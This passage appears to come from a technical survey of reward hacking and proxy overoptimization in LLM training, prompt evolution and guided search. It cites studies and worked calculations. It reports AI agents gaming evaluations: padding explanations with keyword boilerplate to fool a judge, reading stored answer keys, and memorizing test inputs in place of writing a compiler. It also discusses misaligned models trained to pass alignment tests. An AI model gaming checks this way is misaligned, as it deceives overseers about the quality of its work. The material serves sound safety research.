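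Prompts can evolve in the same way as programs. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system for reviewing contracts and code that runs what amounts to an evolutionary search with a population of one. One language model rewrites a prompt, and the system keeps the new version if the measured pass rate doesn't fall.

In one task, a judge model checked whether the system's explanations agreed with those of human reviewers. The judge weighted certain keywords heavily. A mutation added an instruction to wrap every explanation in standard text full of those keywords, and the pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system's precision at identifying defects, which Wahi measured separately, didn't change.

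The test sets were small (9 to 100 cases), and Wahi reports single runs. But rerunning an unchanged test usually moved the result by at most one case, so chance is unlikely to explain such a large jump. Later versions also inherit the error, because the standard text is part of the prompt and affects every answer until an edit removes it.

Another mutation replaced a judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge's replies then lacked the expected ratings, and the software filled each gap with a default rating of 3 out of 5. On average, this default was closer to the human ratings than the original judge's ratings were, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The system therefore selected the broken prompt, and only a human audit found the fault.

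Limiting the length of each edit would not reliably have prevented this. A short instruction can change a model's behaviour on every input, so limiting edit length does not limit KL divergence. Wahi instead relies on mechanical checks that a judge model can't overrule, and on test cases that no system can pass without cheating. Those cases were useful when some agents found stored answer keys and scored 100%, including on a case whose official answer was absurd. The same system scored 68.1% without access to the files.

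### Do exploits accumulate in practice?

These cases show what can happen, but not how often. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* analysed thousands of runs in which agents repeatedly improved code against a visible measure while the researchers hid more realistic tests. The share of cases with reward hacking rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. The breeder's equation would predict this rise if real improvements became harder to find while repeatable errors remained available. However, the study counted any gain on the visible measure without a gain on the hidden tests as reward hacking, so these figures can include ordinary overfitting as well as deliberate tricks.

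*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth et al., 2026) tested coding agents on 30 large programming tasks. Visible tests checked features one at a time, and hidden tests checked whether the same features worked together. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but more search did not eliminate the gap between the visible and hidden pass rates. In an extreme case, an agent asked to write a compiler produced a 2,900-line table of memorized test inputs.

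Keeping the best program found so far produced the largest gap of the three search strategies with one coding agent, but with another, a tree search produced a larger one. A failure on the hidden tests may also be an ordinary bug, so the gap overstates how much cheating there was.

AIDE² gives the clearest evidence that the outcome depends on which score is used for selection. While solving a task, each agent saw only a public score. The outer search compared agents using private scores on data they had never seen, so exploiting the public score gave an agent no advantage. Over 100 steps, the search accepted seven rewrites. Srikanth and colleagues then tested the agents on kernel programming, which had played no part in selection. The rate of reward hacking was 55% for the original agent, 39% for the version from step 47 and 32% for the final one.

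These rates come from 38 tests per agent, so the total fall is from 21 cases to 12. A human-designed agent had a rate of 39%, three cases more than the final evolved agent. That difference could easily be chance, and Srikanth and colleagues couldn't tell which rewrites caused the improvement. The fall is still encouraging, because agents inherit a habit of writing robust solutions just as they inherit an exploit. Private scores are also proxies, so a long enough search could accumulate their errors too, but only errors that an agent could exploit without seeing the scores.

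### Evolution strategies on model weights

Evolution strategies (ES) apply variation and selection directly to a model's weights. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used them to fine-tune language models with up to 8 billion weights. In each round, the algorithm makes N copies of the model, adds random noise εₙ to the weights of copy n, and scores every copy. It then updates the original weights θ by

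θ ← θ + α · (1/N) · Σ Zₙεₙ,

where α is the step size and Zₙ is the copy's score minus the average, divided by the standard deviation. The update adds the noise from high-scoring copies and subtracts the noise from low-scoring ones. A population of 30 was enough, far fewer than the 10,000 or more that earlier work had used on much smaller models.

Evolutionary search selects among whole models rather than individual outputs. Changing a model's weights can raise the probabilities of two equally good answers by different amounts, as in policy-gradient training, so the calibration curve for outputs may not hold.

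Qiu and colleagues report that reinforcement learning tends to exploit the reward when no other penalty restrains it, while evolution strategies (ES) consistently keep the model's behaviour reasonable. They think the main reason is that ES optimizes a distribution of solutions, which is harder to exploit than a single solution. Under ES, an exploit has to keep working when noise changes the weights.

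A simple calculation shows when this would help. Suppose there is a single weight, and the reward has two Gaussian peaks: a broad hill of height 1 and width 10 for good behaviour, and a narrow spike of height 3 and width 0.1 for an exploit. Averaging over noise with a standard deviation of 1 leaves the hill at 0.995 but reduces the spike to 0.30, so ES would favour the hill even though the exploit's peak is higher. If the exploit were as broad as the hill, however, its averaged height would be 2.99 and ES would favour the exploit. Many reward-model errors seem broad in this sense. A bonus for confident language, for example, should survive small changes to the weights.

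ES may also be less prone than GRPO to magnifying proxy error. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026), both update rules divide by a standard deviation. GRPO uses the standard deviation within each prompt's group of answers, so it can magnify proxy error on prompts where quality barely varies. ES uses the standard deviation across the scores of whole models. If each score is an average over many prompts, a difference of 0.01 on one prompt has only a thousandth of the effect of a difference of 10 on another.

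The evidence that evolution strategies (ES) lead to less exploitation than reinforcement learning is still thin. Qiu and colleagues compared the two by training models to give concise answers, a task where a useless answer can score well by being short. That exploit looks broad, so resistance to noise does not obviously explain why ES avoided it. ES may have changed the model less, which a comparison at equal KL divergence could test. The claim also concerns reinforcement learning without an additional penalty, but developers can add a KL penalty to GRPO.

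Their results on Countdown, a number puzzle, are stronger. After training, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 60.5% of puzzles with ES and 32.5% with the better of two versions of GRPO, even though the researchers tuned the settings for GRPO and used one fixed set for ES. This shows that ES can learn well, but Countdown is a weak test of exploitation because it is easy to check exactly whether an arithmetic expression equals its target, which leaves little proxy error to exploit. A fair test of exploitation would train both methods on the same flawed reward, tune GRPO's KL penalty, stop both at the same proxy score, and then have experts grade the outputs.

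## Experiments that run several methods on the same proxy

Optimizing the same proxy with several methods can show whether they divide the gain in proxy score differently between true quality and proxy error. Researchers first have to decide whether equal optimization means equal KL divergence, equal proxy score or equal compute, and this choice can change which method looks best.

### What to hold equal

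Comparing methods at equal KL divergence shows how much quality each one gains for a given change in the output distribution. Comparing them at equal proxy score comes closest to testing the conditioning claim, since the calibration curve predicts quality from scores. Comparing them at equal compute shows how much quality a developer gets from a given amount of compute.

Whether best-of-100 or training uses less compute depends on how many answers the developer needs. Best-of-100 generates 99 extra outputs for every answer, while training uses most of its compute once. A training run that generates a million outputs uses about as much compute as the extra outputs best-of-100 generates for 10,000 answers, if we ignore the compute for updating the weights.

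Best-of-n may also be unable to catch up with RL at any practical number of samples. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025) uses RL to train a model to write programs that draw pictures. The trained model stayed ahead of an early checkpoint when both used best-of-n. By extrapolation, its lead would not disappear until somewhere between 1 million and 100 million samples. An earlier study on mathematics tasks had put the crossover at 100 to 1,000 samples.

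### Best-of-n and PPO against one gold standard

Gao and colleagues ran the experiment that most later work copies. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project as the gold standard and labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the answer it scored higher. They kept 10% of the pairs for validation and trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model against each proxy using best-of-n and PPO, with no KL penalty in the main PPO runs.

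Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gain in gold score followed

best-of-n: R = d · (a − b·d)

PPO: R = d · (a − b·ln d),

where a and b depend on the method and the proxy. Best-of-n peaks at d = a/(2b). With a = 1 and b = 0.2, it gains 1.25 points by 6.25 nats and loses them all by 25 nats. In general, the best-of-n formula returns to the starting quality at four times the KL divergence of its peak, and the PPO formula at about 7.4 times.

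Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trial and error. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), then tested it up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats), and it predicted the new gold scores well. The PPO formula probably fails close to the starting model, where its slope is infinite. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

They interpret *a* and *b* as two kinds of loss. Proxy scores grew roughly in proportion to *d*. Independent Gaussian noise accounts for a fixed share of each gain in proxy score, so they treat the gap between the proxy's slope and *a* as the loss to noise. They attribute the *b* term, which makes the gold score fall, mostly to outputs unlike those the proxy learned from. Larger proxies had a smaller *b* with both methods, while the same value of *a* fitted the PPO runs for every proxy size.

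If developers retrain the proxy between k rounds of RL that each cover a distance of d/k, and a and b stay the same, the total gain rises by b·d·ln k. With b = 0.2 and d = 5, four rounds add 1.4 points. Under this interpretation, retraining reduces the loss from unfamiliar outputs but leaves the loss to noise unchanged. Gao and colleagues derived this from the formula and did not test it.

PPO needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to make it decline. Best-of-n's divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, while PPO's grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

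The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score. Best-of-n satisfies the conditioning claim exactly, so its curve is a reasonable prediction for PPO if the claim holds there too. Early in training, PPO fell short of this prediction, needing a higher proxy score than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, but it later peaked at a higher gold score than best-of-n. Part of the difference could come from how widely each method spreads its scores, because that spread affects average quality when the calibration curve bends.

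Adding a KL penalty to PPO raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence from the initial policy but did not measurably raise the gold score. The gold score depended only on that divergence, so the penalty acted like early stopping. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be sensitive to the training settings.

They also varied the size of the model they were optimizing. A 6-billion-parameter model started with a higher gold score than a smaller one and gained less from optimization. For both models, the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. The amount of preference data mattered more. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance.

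These results come from one set of prompts and one family of models that is now old, although Gao and colleagues saw visually similar results on a web-browsing task. The gold standard is also a reward model, so its errors may resemble the proxy's. The experiment also can't detect where the gold score differs from what people want. Gao and colleagues add that their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that their formulas might fail for models that can.

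### Newer comparisons

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, compared best-of-n, PPO, GRPO and DPO with the highest average score that any method could reach at each KL divergence. The exponential tilt q* reaches that limit, and its gain in average score is

β · (KL(q*‖p) + KL(p‖q*)).

This follows from the tilt's formula, in which ln(q*/p) equals U/β − ln Z. Subtracting the average of this expression over p from its average over q* cancels ln Z. In the earlier example with scores of 1, 2 and 3 and β = 1, the two divergences are 0.323 and 0.327. Their sum, 0.65, equals the rise in average score from 1.70 to 2.35. Fewer than 1,000 base outputs per prompt were usually enough to estimate the gain, so a developer can calculate the limit before training.

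The experiments used a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters for summarization and Zephyr-7B for safety. Best-of-n stayed close to the limit throughout, but needed almost 10,000 draws per prompt at the high end. PPO, GRPO and DPO were well below the limit at every divergence, even though the researchers searched widely for good training settings and reported the best run. DPO was also at a disadvantage because it learned from the preference data without using the reward model.

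The shortfall suggests that much of the trained models' KL divergence came from changes that did not raise the score, such as favouring some outputs over others with equal scores. A method that reweights outputs only by score could also fall short if its weights raised the score inefficiently, but best-of-n falls only slightly short even though its weights differ from the tilt's. The shortfall is therefore fairly strong evidence that training did more than reweight outputs by score.

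Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured only the score they were optimizing, so their results don't show which method produced the best answers. A method can also be efficient at raising proxy error. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) used a separate gold model, with Gemma models and best-of-n up to n = 405. Of the three proxies it compared, the standard reward model gave the highest proxy scores and the lowest gold scores.

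### Ensembles under both methods

If reward models make different mistakes, combining several of them should make any one mistake harder to exploit. Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) by repeating Gao and colleagues' design with open models. They trained five proxies on the same data with different random seeds. In some experiments, they flipped a quarter of the preference labels to imitate disagreement between human raters.

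The experiment combined the five proxy scores by taking the mean, by taking the lowest, or by subtracting a multiple of their variance from the mean. Suppose one answer gets 2 from every proxy, while another gets 1 from four proxies and 9 from the fifth. Taking the mean ranks the second answer higher, 2.6 to 2, but taking the lowest score ranks the first higher, as does subtracting the variance with any reasonable penalty.

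With best-of-n up to n = 12,500, the lowest-score and variance rules showed no overoptimization, but the mean rule did when the labels were noisy. For proxies with 44 million parameters, ensembles improved the final gold score over a single proxy by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones.

Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. The two cautious rules reduced it but did not eliminate it until Coste and colleagues added a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01. A single proxy needed a coefficient of 0.2, which reduced performance a lot. The proxies' scores also showed that PPO was exploiting disagreement between them. With clean labels, the variance between proxies almost tripled when PPO optimized their mean, but rose only slightly under the variance rule.

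PPO probably moved further from the starting model than best-of-n, but the plots can't show how much further. Best-of-n's divergence comes from the usual formula, while PPO's is estimated as half the average squared log ratio of the new and old probabilities. That estimate is accurate for small changes but can be far too high for large ones. If a Gaussian's mean shifts by 4.5 standard deviations, the true divergence is about 10 nats, but the estimate is about 60.

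Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained five T5 models from scratch at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each five times, producing 25 reward models per size and task. Models of the same size had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data, but two reward models from different pretraining runs chose different best-of-16 responses more than half the time.

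Ensembles of separately pretrained reward models worked best. In best-of-n on Reddit summaries, a larger reward model scored the selected summary higher than the starting model's 90% of the time when the selection used a separately pretrained ensemble, 87.3% when the ensemble's members shared their pretraining, and 85.3% when it used a single reward model. In RL, weakening the KL penalty sometimes lowered the larger model's scores while raising the score being optimized. This happened most often with single reward models and least often with separately pretrained ensembles.

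Some errors survived because every member shared them:

- In dialogue, the share of answers containing lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50%.
- Summaries trained for general quality doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the source.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers.

Eisenstein and colleagues documented these changes under RL, so their results don't show how strongly best-of-n would produce them. The researchers suggest that RL moves outputs into regions where all the reward models make the same extrapolation errors. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a matching result for the exponential tilt. As an ensemble grows, the outcome approaches that of optimizing the limit of its members' average score, which includes any bias they share.

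### Guided search

Best-of-n sampling scores only finished answers, while guided search also scores partial ones and uses its remaining compute to extend those that score well. In beam search, for example, a model writes several possible next steps for each partial solution, and the search keeps the highest-scoring few and repeats. The scorer is often a process reward model, which rates individual steps of reasoning.

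Guided search doesn't change the model's weights, but it reweights answers by more than their final scores. Two solutions with the same final score can have different chances of being returned, because the search may discard one early if its third step scores low. A calibration curve for finished answers therefore can't predict the results of guided search.

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) found that beam search beat best-of-n on harder questions and with small compute budgets, but did worse on easier questions and with large budgets. Choosing the method by question difficulty nearly beat best-of-n while using as little as a quarter of the compute.

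Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, found a similar reversal as the number of samples grew. They compared beam search with repeated sampling, counting a problem as solved if any finished solution was correct. With one finished solution per grade-school problem, beam search guided by a process reward model solved over 20% more problems than repeated sampling. With 32, it solved about 5% fewer, and on harder competition problems nearly 30% fewer. Beam search did worse at 32 even though it used far more computation per finished solution, generating eight candidates for each surviving path at every step.

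In 77% to 89% of the failed searches examined, the search found and then discarded a partial solution that could have led to the right answer. These comparisons don't show that best-of-n would do better, because best-of-n must also pick the correct solution from the finished ones using only the imperfect scorer.

*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) directly compared tree search with best-of-n, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and its process reward model. Tree search used more compute but did not beat best-of-n. The reward model estimated the value of partial solutions poorly, and its scores became less reliable as solutions got longer.

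Joo and Klabjan (2026) show in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* how such errors add up. A search that keeps only one path fails, and can't recover, if at any step a hopeless partial solution gets a lucky score that beats every viable one. If the chance of this is 5% at each of 20 steps, the search stays on a viable path only 36% of the time. Generating more candidates makes it more likely that at least one is viable, but also that a hopeless one gets a lucky score. Keeping several paths helps because the search then fails only if several hopeless candidates outscore every viable one.

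Their proof assumes that scores are noisiest early in a solution, whereas scores in the Qwen experiments became less reliable with depth, but the errors compound in both cases.

Joo and Klabjan's remedy is to keep partial solutions that differ from one another, on the assumption that similar ones have similar scoring errors. The search subtracts a penalty from the total score of the partial solutions it keeps. The penalty is 2B for two nearly identical ones and 1.41B for two unrelated ones, where B reflects how large the scoring errors might be. The search therefore accepts a lower-scoring second partial solution if it differs enough from the first. This improved guided search by 17% to 35% on average and beat the other methods, including those that score only finished answers, in 14 of 16 settings.

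Guided search can also work well without such a correction. In *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (2025), beam search for images consistently beat random search with the same scorer while using 54% of the compute. Some searches still exploited their scorers. For instance, a scorer trained on visual appeal could favour attractive images that didn't match details of the prompt.

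### Moving the error

Wahi's five-output calculation changes where a proxy's errors are while keeping everything else the same, which is hard to do in experiments on real models. The result given earlier was for proxy B, which overrates the most common output, whereas proxy A overrates two rare ones.

| Output | Base probability | True quality | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
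| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Wahi applies best-of-n, the exponential tilt and a restricted tilt that stands in for changing a prompt. The restricted tilt can only shift probability along one fixed direction, from a towards e or back, and only up to a limit. The table below gives the average true quality for some settings of each method.

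| Method | With proxy A | With proxy B |
|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Best-of-8 | 0.68 | 0.003 |
| Best-of-4,096 | 0.10 | almost 0 |
| Exponential tilt, β = 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Restricted tilt at its limit | 0.60 | 0.04 |

With eight draws, best-of-n is the best of the three methods with proxy A and the worst with proxy B. With 4,096 draws, it is the worst with both. The restricted tilt does well with proxy A because it can't concentrate on output e but can easily reach output a.

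Comparing the methods at matched KL divergence changes their order again, and the restricted tilt now has the lowest average quality with both proxies. At about 1.2 nats with proxy A, average quality is 0.68 for best-of-9, 0.67 for the tilt and 0.60 for the restricted tilt. At about 0.44 nats with proxy B, it is 0.12 for the tilt and 0.04 for the restricted tilt, with best-of-n between them.

The methods differ only in how much weight they give each score. No two outputs share a score, so the average quality at each score (the calibration curve) never changes, and none of these differences involves a departure from conditioning. So if RL and best-of-n end with different true quality in an experiment, that alone can't show that RL changed the calibration curve.

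In another of Wahi's examples, three outputs are equally likely and all worthless, and the proxy overrates only the second. Shifting probability towards the first output, with a KL divergence of 0.28 nats, lowers the average error, while shifting it towards the second raises the error with a divergence of only 0.013 nats. If errors are bounded within a range of M, however, the average error can rise by at most M·√(KL/2), whichever method causes the change.

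### Training on a proxy or only selecting by it

A developer with a good test can include it in training or save it for choosing between finished models. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* argues strongly for saving it. Suppose 10% of the developer's training ideas produce an aligned model, meaning one that does what its developers intend. The test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If the developer trains models from randomly chosen ideas until one passes, Bayes' rule gives a 50% chance that it is aligned.

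If the developer instead penalizes failing the test during training, the post predicts that the chance will stay at about 10%. This prediction assumes that every misaligned model that fails has weights very close to those of a misaligned model that passes, so training can make a model pass while leaving it misaligned. The post compares this to giving a million pounds to someone who can say a certain sentence in French. Asking passers-by to translate it finds French speakers, but advertising the sentence in advance attracts people who look up the translation.

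The 50% follows from the assumptions, but the 10% is, as the post acknowledges, a guess about gradient descent. Training on a proxy can raise quality above the base rate. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, PPO raised the gold score substantially before the score declined. The guess is most plausible when passing the test dishonestly takes a much smaller change than becoming aligned.

Selection also has drawbacks. Only 18% of models pass in this example, so the developer has to train between five and six on average to get one that passes. If 1% of models are aligned and they are twice as likely to pass as the rest, a model that passes has only a 2% chance of being aligned. A commenter added that training ideas tend to succeed or fail together, so trying more of them may not help.

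Another commenter objected that training on the test can also raise the share of aligned models, and that this may outweigh the damage to the test. Suppose that after such training, all aligned models and 80% of misaligned ones pass. If 40% of models are now aligned, a passing model has a 45% chance of being aligned, slightly worse than with selection alone. If 60% are aligned, the chance is 65%, and nearly every model passes. Nobody in the discussion had measurements to show which case is more realistic.

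Selection also becomes more like training as the developer repeats it. Picking the best of ten independently trained models is best-of-10 applied to models, so it can make any particular flaw at most ten times as likely. If the developer uses each round of results to design the next models, the process becomes an evolutionary search and that limit no longer holds. According to the post, developers can overfit to a test in this way, but this is much less of a problem in practice than training on the test directly.

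A developer can also train on one measure and select by another, if the two measures have different errors. In Eisenstein and colleagues' RL experiments, a judge model that was not trained on the same preference data detected declines in quality that the larger reward model did not detect.
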